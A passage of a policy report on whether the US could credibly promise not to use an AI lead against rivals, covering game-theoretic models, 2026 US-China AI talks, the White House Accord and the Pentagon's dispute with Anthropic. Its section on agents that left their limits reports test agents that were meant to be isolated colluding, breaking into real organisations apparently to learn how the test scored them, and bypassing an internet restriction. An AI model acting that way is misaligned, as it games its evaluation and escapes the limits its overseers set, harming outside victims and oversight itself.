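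This result, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect, holds only if ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research, but not so valuable that nobody would accept a deal. Discoveries must also be frequent, transformative AI some way off, and the stakes high. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because a race is less frightening. Under other conditions, a large gap prevents a race too. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard far behind gives up, and if accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share with any laggard to keep it from causing them.

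Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader gives only money, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so they never make the deal. A single large payment at the start doesn't solve the problem, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology does, because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat.

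Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the nuclear powers promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. A decade earlier, American intelligence had judged that several of the countries that later objected to the treaty's first draft could build a bomb within ten years. Some scholars deny that the treaty was such a bargain, but those countries did get the promise of technology added before the United Nations approved the text.

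The model doesn't cover restraint after the race, because it ends when one side reaches transformative AI. By then the laggard has accepted that it will come second, and threatening to resume racing no longer gives it any leverage. The model also gives it no option to attack. A sharing deal could therefore postpone the danger and make the period before a breakthrough calmer, but a laggard that expected to be subjugated afterwards would still face the same choice as D in Fearon's model. To avoid that choice, it would have to doubt that the leader could or would subjugate it, or get a guarantee that would still hold once it could no longer compete.

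### If China were ahead

These models apply no matter which country leads. If China were about to build superintelligence first, the United States would be the declining state and would have to decide whether to believe a Chinese pledge of restraint. China's missiles in the Spratly Islands would make such a pledge harder to believe.

A state that is stronger today has more reason to attack. Suppose China's chance of winning a war is 0.4 now and will rise to 1. The United States could expect 6 from attacking, minus its losses, and still only 1 from waiting, so it would gain by attacking if its losses were below 5, instead of 4. But it would face Chinese nuclear retaliation, and Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike apply to Chinese AI as much as to American AI. If China's shortage of computing power is as serious as Delaney suggests, the United States might also be able to slow China's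 project without a war by tightening limits on chips.

Delaney expects the United States to back down partly because he thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. That reason would not apply to China, whose leaders do not have to win elections. In any case, Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

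Delaney writes that Russia may have more reason than either to sabotage the leader, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard gets technology from the leader by threatening to race, but Russia could not do this because it lacks the ability to compete.

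## How the United States could show restraint, and what it has said

A state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage in AI could try to remove its rivals' reason to attack by convincing them that it would never use the advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell of the research group GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, works out how the United States might do this. They define restraint narrowly, as a decision by the United States not to threaten another country's survival, even if its AI systems made that easy. The United States could still use AI to grow richer and to win ordinary disputes.

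Even this narrow promise would matter if a rival believed it. In the earlier example, if D feared subjugation, it would attack whenever war cost it less than 13. Without that fear, it would attack only if war cost it less than 4. R could therefore make an attack much less attractive without giving up anything in dispute.

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be reassuring an adversary for its own benefit, because even a war it won would probably be extremely damaging. This is their answer to Americans who might object to offering any reassurance. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

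### Future power and changing aims

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. One is that a decisive advantage would be worth far more than any loss the United States could accept today. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt now, but it might matter little to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

The other obstacle is that a government's aims can change, because new people take office or the same people come to want more. No official has ever held this much power, so a rival may assume that anyone who got it would be tempted to use it.

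### A restrained leader and an aggressive one

To see which signals could overcome these obstacles, Patell and Guest adapt a 1997 model by Fearon in which a state tries to prove that it is willing to fight. In their version, R tries to prove that it is restrained, meaning that it would gain nothing by dominating D. An aggressive R would gain a lot. R knows which type it is, but D does not. R sends a signal, and D then attacks or waits. If D waits, R gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate D.

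Suppose that each side loses 5 in a war, and that if R dominates D, an aggressive R gains 10 and D loses 20. If D waits and R holds back, both get 0. D attacks if it thinks the chance that R will dominate it is above one in four (5/20). The table shows R's payoff with no signal, with a sunk cost of 3, and with a promise that carries a penalty of 12 for dominating D.

| | D attacks | D waits, R dominates | D waits, R holds back |
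|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive R, no signal | −5 | 10 | 0 |
| Aggressive R, sunk cost of 3 | −8 | 7 | −3 |
| Aggressive R, penalty of 12 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| Restrained R, no signal | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrained R, sunk cost of 3 | −8 | −3 | −3 |
| Restrained R, penalty of 12 | −5 | −12 | 0 |

If D waited whenever R bore the sunk cost, a restrained R would bear it, because −3 is better than −5. An aggressive R would bear it too, because 7 is better than −5, so D would learn nothing about which type it faced. Raising the cost would not help. A restrained R would accept a cost of at most 5 to avoid a war, while an aggressive R would accept up to 15, because it would also gain the chance to dominate D. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive R would therefore also deter a restrained one.

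Sunk costs can be better at making threats credible than at making promises of restraint credible. A government that cares more about a disputed island has more reason to pay for mobilising its troops, so mobilising is evidence that it would fight. But a dangerous government has the most need to look harmless, so its willingness to pay a sunk cost is not evidence of restraint. Costs that R must pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail to show restraint for the same reason.

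A penalty that R suffers only if it dominates D can deter even an aggressive R. Dominating D is worth 10 to an aggressive R, so with a penalty of 12 it would get −2 by dominating and 0 by holding back. It therefore holds back, and D does not need to know which kind of leader it faces. If the penalty is only 8, an aggressive R still gains 2 by dominating D, so it breaks its promise. Tying hands works only if the penalty is at least 10.

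A promise would reveal R's type in one case. An aggressive leader might fear that D would catch up if R left its advantage unused. If the leader expected to lose at least 5 that way, and the penalty for domination was 15 or more, the leader would do no better by promising than by fighting at once. Only a restrained leader would then have a clear reason to promise.

Patell and Guest also let a restrained R turn aggressive after D has decided to wait. D then waits only if the chance of this is at most the cost of war divided by the cost of being dominated, which is again one in four. If each new government had a 20 percent chance of turning aggressive, D could tolerate one change of government but not two, since the combined chance would be 36 percent. They present such changes as a problem even for tying hands, but in their game a penalty of 10 or more would also stop a leader who had turned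 aggressive. Changing aims are dangerous if the penalty is below 10, or if a later leader wants domination more than either side expected when they set it.

### Where a large enough penalty could come from

The most familiar penalty for breaking a promise is public anger. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain by it, and the survey evidence on this is mixed. Other governments normally punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. It would still lose something, since leading willing partners may be better than ruling by force. Patell and Guest think this loss alone is probably too small to make a promise credible.

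Congress could make a breach harder by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. But a law worded like a bill introduced in 2014 might not cover a strike with AI weapons, which could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. That bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Presidents can also delay telling most of Congress about covert operations, under exceptions that Patell and Guest think could let them delay indefinitely. Tighter rules would help a little, but announcing them could also lead rivals to think that new AI weapons were on the way.

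A more direct approach is for R to hand over something valuable and get it back only if it keeps its promise. Quek, who classified signals of this kind, gives the example of bomb shelters, which cost money at once but save lives if the state goes to war as it threatened. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the state recovers what it spent by staying peaceful. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the United States broke its word.

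If the United States got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping many AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American firms could use the chips over the internet while the United States kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke it. This resembles the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among several countries so that each could seize those on its soil. But chips become outdated much faster than uranium plants, so the United States could slowly escape the penalty by not sending new chips.

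The escrow would also have to be worth as much as everything the leading state could gain by domination, and no legislature is likely to hand over that much. An aggressive leader might then take the assets back by force. It would have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone, but the host would need the courage to defy a state that could defeat anyone.

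The penalty could instead be automatic. Under the nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could start a countdown to the return of United Nations sanctions, which would take effect unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Similarly, a device might cut the power to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. However, a false alarm would disarm the United States when it had done nothing wrong, and a rival would have a strong incentive to cause one.

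### Giving up the ability to dominate

The United States could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". It might build missiles that disable themselves in a rival's airspace, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. It might also build AI systems that cannot or will not design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Such a guarantee would deal with both obstacles, because it would hold no matter how much a future leader stood to gain or how aggressive that leader was.

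A rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knew about had these limits, and that the United States had no other systems. Confirming the limits is hard because developers want to keep their methods secret, and because anyone who has a copy of an AI system can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. Showing that no other systems exist is the problem Iraq had in 2003, when it could not prove that it had no hidden weapons. Ruling out a secret AI system might mean tracking computing power across the United States.

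Checking the systems would still not be enough. An AI system with no obvious military use could help to invent a weapon that works without it, or to build a successor with no limits. The owner of weapons that fire only in self-defence might trick them into detecting an attack. A rule about location is easier to verify than a rule about who attacked first, but it would reassure a rival only if it covered most of the American arsenal.

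### A rival that is unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that it would be hard to prove restraint to a rival certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They think several measures combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. A rival that was less sure, or that expected to catch up eventually, would be easier to reassure.

In the example, D attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 25 percent. Suppose D sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 90 percent chance that the United States would then dominate D. The overall chance is 27 percent, so D attacks. Lowering the 90 percent to 80 would bring the overall chance down to 24 percent, and D would not attack. But if D were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would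 get it, the United States would have to lower the 90 percent to 25 to prevent an attack.

Even a small penalty could partly reassure D. In the game, a penalty from tying hands deters either every aggressive leader or none, because they would all gain exactly 10 from domination. If D thought that some of them would gain only 5, it would expect a penalty of 6 to deter those leaders and would be somewhat less afraid.

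Relying on rivals' doubt is risky because it may not last. If American AI began to improve very quickly, rivals would become more certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, just when American promises mattered most. Escrow arrangements and inspections would take years to negotiate, so the United States would need to start while rivals still thought the danger was remote and American officials saw little reason to act.

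### Other meanings of restraint

Patell and Guest cite several shorter, rather different proposals for restraint. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The important promise here is the declining state's, which it would have most reason to break just before its rival pulled ahead. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, but relies mainly on dispersing and protecting data centres and keeping the ability to retaliate. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must strike or submit. If he is right, few of the more drastic measures would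 be necessary.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against fast-changing AI weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. Resilience protects a country whatever its rivals promise. If China took similar steps, it would have less need to trust American pledges, so Chinese resilience may be more valuable to American security than it first appears.

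In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, the political scientists Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments that puts economic strength first. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. If the United States followed their advice, it might look less threatening, but it would have promised nothing about a decisive lead, and its economic focus could make that lead larger. They also note that the first year of President Trump's second term was marked by overseas raids and threats to seize land. If a record of restraint makes a strong state's promises more believable, as Cebul and colleagues found, that year did not help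 make American promises believable.

### Keeping the lead

Most of what the American government has said about AI and China concerns staying ahead. Its National Security Strategy, as quoted by CSIS, says AI "will decide the future of military power". Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to an AI alert system with Xi in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

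None of these statements promises restraint, so acting on them would not break such a promise. They are easy to believe because they describe what the United States wants to do anyway. They are not threats to dominate China either, since a government can want to lead for commercial reasons or its own defence. But a Chinese official who took the National Security Strategy literally would expect AI to determine which country was stronger, and would find nothing in these statements about what the United States would do after that.

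Chinese statements sound more restrained than American ones but would be about as easy to abandon. China has promised since 1974 never to seek hegemony, which would presumably rule out dominating other countries through AI, but it has never given those countries a new way to punish it for breaking that promise. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China wanted AI "for good and for all" and a central role for the United Nations in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China could abandon this position with little consequence, and its veto would protect it from any penalty in the Security Council.

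### The AI dialogue of 2026

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't necessarily mean that the talks concern a decisive lead. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and Guo continued to call the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue.

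The incident channel is the most practical part. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

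If the United States promised to report incidents but hid an accident, and China found out, China might stop reporting its own and might mistake the next American accident for an attack. Both countries therefore have a reason to keep this promise as long as each can hurt the other. But the reporting channel doesn't limit either country's AI, and a country with a decisive advantage would have much less to fear from a misunderstanding.

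On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him saying they would share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Either country could stop sharing its methods at any time and would lose only what it was learning from the other.

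Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in data centres there. American companies are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

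Selling older chips is a little like the deal that Stafford and Trager modelled, in which the leader hands over past discoveries to keep the laggard close. In their model the laggard gives up its own research in return, which China has not offered to do. A sale would still be stronger evidence of American intentions than a speech, because the United States could not easily take the chips back, but Trump's suggestion alone did not commit him to one.

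Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi himself said, more generally, that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

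Either government could break the military promise with little consequence, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a person or a machine approved a strike. They may keep it anyway, since no commander wants weapons that start a war by themselves. But the promise would not protect China from an American government with a decisive advantage, because the president could personally order every step of an attack.

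BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the Chinese account of the meeting, described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, included only a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The governments had planned another round of their AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether officials held a round separate from the summit.

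At the start of the meeting, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He had about two years left in office, and his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. Even if Xi believed him, a Chinese official planning for 2030 would have to ask what the next president would do.

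## Whether a government can bind its AI firms and their systems

The American government owned the battleships it scrapped after 1922 and the atomic bombs it offered to give up in 1946, but private companies own the most advanced American AI systems. A president who promised restraint with AI would therefore be making a promise about what Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and their systems will do, as well as what later presidents will do.

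The government might decide to break a promise of restraint and get the AI it needed from a company. The promise could also fail against the government's wishes, if a company or an AI system did something the president had said would not happen. A company that can defy the government makes the promise harder to break deliberately, but also harder to keep.

Foreign governments may not distinguish between the companies and the state. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research that found Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. That view was reasonable. Private contractors make many of the American military's systems, and the Pentagon has since awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI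 and xAI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

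Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent board committee will oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding", a phrase in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but they are not legally binding. The signatories wrote only that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI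 accord*, so a company can choose a sympathetic auditor. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might face a case for deceiving its customers, but one that openly dropped its audits would suffer little beyond bad publicity.

The government has since added deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December that each company would set up its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines help a little, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but there is still no penalty for missing them.

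A penalty could come later. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the government's new Super Intelligence Force, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. The self-regulatory organisation that polices American stockbrokers can fine its members or expel them from the business. An AI body with similar powers would make it much harder for the companies to ignore the Accord.

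Because of competition law, AI companies may need the government's permission to bind one another to slower development. Even the planned meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

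For a foreign rival, the Accord's more serious limitation is its scope. The companies promised that their models would not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways", but a Chinese general worries at least as much about deliberate intrusions. The Accord does not limit what the American government may do with the models it buys, so even if the companies complied perfectly, an American pledge of restraint would be about as credible as before.

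### How the government's own rules have changed

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (The White House, 2024). Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on those commitments, but Trump revoked it when he returned to office, according to AGORA's database entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

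Seventeen months later Trump signed his own order letting the government examine powerful models before their release. PPC Land, a trade news site, considers its logic identical to that of the review he had abolished. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, but Trump put off signing it after companies and investors objected, and the final version allowed 30 days. Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary and reports that Trump explained the delay by saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

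A leading state is reluctant to regulate its own companies because it thinks rules would shrink its lead. This obstacle differs from the one in the bargaining models, where a leading state can't credibly promise restraint because it will later gain by breaking its word. A rival that wanted an American promise about what AI companies will do would be asking the government to use powers it has so far preferred not to use.

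### Laws that compel

The US government has considerable power over its AI firms. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other customers' orders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department can also use export controls to forbid sales of chips and software abroad, and companies that violate these controls risk heavy fines and prosecution.

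Congress went much further with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act transferred the Manhattan Project to a civilian commission and gave the government ownership of all material that could be used to make a bomb. It also forbade sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In one respect, the Act made an American promise more believable, because any later international agreement approved by Congress, or any treaty approved by the Senate, would override conflicting parts of the Act. If the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan, no American company could have gone on making bomb material on its own account.

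Some newer laws restrict companies instead of enlisting them. Several American states now require AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. Congress is considering a bill with similar principles, the FRONTIER Act. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. This gives an outside authority power over American companies, but the Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes.

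| Law | What it can make a company do | What it adds to an American pledge of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing | Some protection against accidents, if companies comply |
| Defense Production Act | Serve the military first, and report on its models | Helps a president get the means to break the pledge |
| Export controls | Stop selling to a rival | Nothing, since they protect the lead |
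| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Give up private ownership of bomb material | Lets the government answer for the whole country |
| Illinois law | Undergo safety audits | Some protection against accidents |
| EU AI Act | Document models and reduce serious risks | Much the same, since it exempts military use |

Most of the strong laws give the government power over companies, and none gives a company or a foreign state much power over how the American government uses AI. An AI version of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would reassure a rival that no American company would act against the president's wishes. It would also put every advanced system under the president's direct control, which is what the rival fears.

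### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the American military could do with its AI. The Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, had been using the company's Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of American citizens. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company demanded assurances on both points and the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

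The department invoked a rarely used law on the security of government supply chains, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. It could have let the contract run down as usual instead. According to the opening of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from all business with it, including business unrelated to the military.

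Anthropic sued in two courts, under two laws, and got opposite rulings. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She called the official record of its reasons "slim" and found officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. She saw no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model. Formosa Deportiva's reprint of an ABC News report, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, quotes this part of her ruling.

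On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the department's other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains how both courts could be right. The law Judge Lin applied required a bad motive on the company's part. The appeals court did not dispute that, or her finding that Anthropic had no such motive, but it was applying a different law, the supply chain law, which it read as requiring only that the department's fear be reasonable.

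The majority of the US federal court thought the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon worried that soldiers might die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company probably had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition of such a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

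The department's worry is fair. An army needs equipment that does what its commanders expect, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Even someone who thinks the restrictions were wise can doubt that a private firm should have the last word on them.

Neither side could make the other accept its terms. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and neither court ordered it to remove them, but it lost the business of the department and of contractors on defence work. The government could not make Anthropic sell it an unrestricted Claude by labelling the company a risk, but it could replace Claude if another company would sell it a similar system without the restrictions. By September, the department had begun removing Claude from its systems, while the rest of the federal government remained free to use it.

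The majority's reasoning makes it harder to make restraint credible through the AI systems themselves. One measure Patell and Guest list is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. A company that did this on its own initiative would be selling the department a model with built-in refusals, and the court has now accepted such refusals as part of the reason for excluding a supplier. The limits would survive in a military system only if the government agreed to them, and even then a later government could ask for a version without them.

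The case is not over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

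### Companies' promises about their own conduct

A company also has to bind its own later managers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more dangerous models if it did not yet have adequate safeguards for them. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported in February 2026 that under a new version, effective on the 24th of that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

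Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer would not stop the others. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would have less influence and worse models for safety research. This is a serious argument, and any company in a close race could make it honestly. Critics object that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, because that is when a company is most tempted to skip precautions. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen that pausing would mean falling behind. Outsiders now have reason to expect that it will revise other promises when they become hard to keep.

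Suppose a company needs four months to make a model safe. If it is six months ahead of its rivals, it can pause that long and still lead by two. If it is two months ahead, the same pause would leave it two months behind, and terms like Anthropic's would let it continue developing the model. If every developer adopted these terms, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead over all the rest. If the top two companies were close together, no developer would have to pause.

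A longer lead makes a promise to slow down easier to keep, because the leader has time to spare, whereas in the bargaining models it makes a promise not to dominate others harder to keep, because the leader has more to gain by breaking it. If an American company paused when it was far ahead, it would give China time to catch up, which might reassure Chinese officials more than a speech would. But the company judges for itself how large its lead is, and it may not know what its competitors have yet to release.

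In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It made the promise because a race late in development might leave no time for safety precautions.

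Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the promise, and OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned and how close they are. A company with a low opinion of its competitors' values would never have to act on it. Investors who had paid for a chance at the lead would also resist giving it to someone else. OpenAI would be very unlikely to judge a Chinese state project value-aligned, so keeping the promise would probably mean two American companies joining forces. That might make the last stage safer, but it would increase the American lead over China.

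Since the summer, some companies have offered outsiders a better view of what they do. In September Amodei called for the industry to "pace" the frontier and committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that OpenAI would do the same. By 19 November OpenAI had what the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators" (*AI #195*). Such evaluators could reveal that a company had broken a promise, which makes breaking it more embarrassing, but they can't stop the company from doing so. On the day that newsletter appeared, Anthropic was selling shares to the public, and its new shareholders will have a reason to dislike expensive pauses.

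### Agents that left their limits

Even a government and a company that both mean to keep a promise may fail if the company cannot control its systems. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026 while testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry.

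METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. It found no sign that anyone at OpenAI had wanted them to attack a real company.

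Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some of which ran as early as April.

OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. During that week, OpenAI could not have given anyone an accurate account of what its systems had done. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials might have denied involvement in good faith and been wrong, and Chinese officials could not have told an honest mistake from a lie. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September would help only after the developer knew what had happened.

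OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after another agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during training, the company said it would pause most remaining work that let its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

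This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue to keep its systems within limits, even when no law requires it. But the delay was short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, about seven weeks after the report that it had shelved the model. A foreign government cannot tell from the release alone whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or decided to tolerate more of it.

Small failure rates matter when a company runs many agents. If an agent stays within its limits in 99.9 percent of tasks and failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 tasks is 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). In the Hugging Face case, the failures were far from independent because the agents were in contact with one another. That contact makes a breach by one agent more dangerous than it would be if failures were independent.

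A rival should therefore give little weight to a promise that American AI systems will never attack its computers. It should instead ask for measures that still work when a system misbehaves, such as quick reports and compensation. It should also be careful about treating an intrusion by an American agent as a deliberate act of the US government. A surprise attack on a rival's nuclear forces would have to go exactly as planned, and agents that stray from their tasks are poorly suited to that. The failures of 2026 make an accident more likely, but they also give a rival some reason to doubt that the United States could soon use such systems to carry out a disarming strike.

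### Can disobedient firms make a promise more believable?

The quarrel with Anthropic raises doubts about whether the American government can carry out its promises, but it may reassure those who worry that the government will choose to break them. Ikenberry thought that democracies could bind themselves more firmly than other states, and Congress's control over naval spending made the American promise of 1922 easier to believe. An AI company that refuses to take part in an attack, or a judge who protects it for refusing, might also make a promise of restraint easier to believe.

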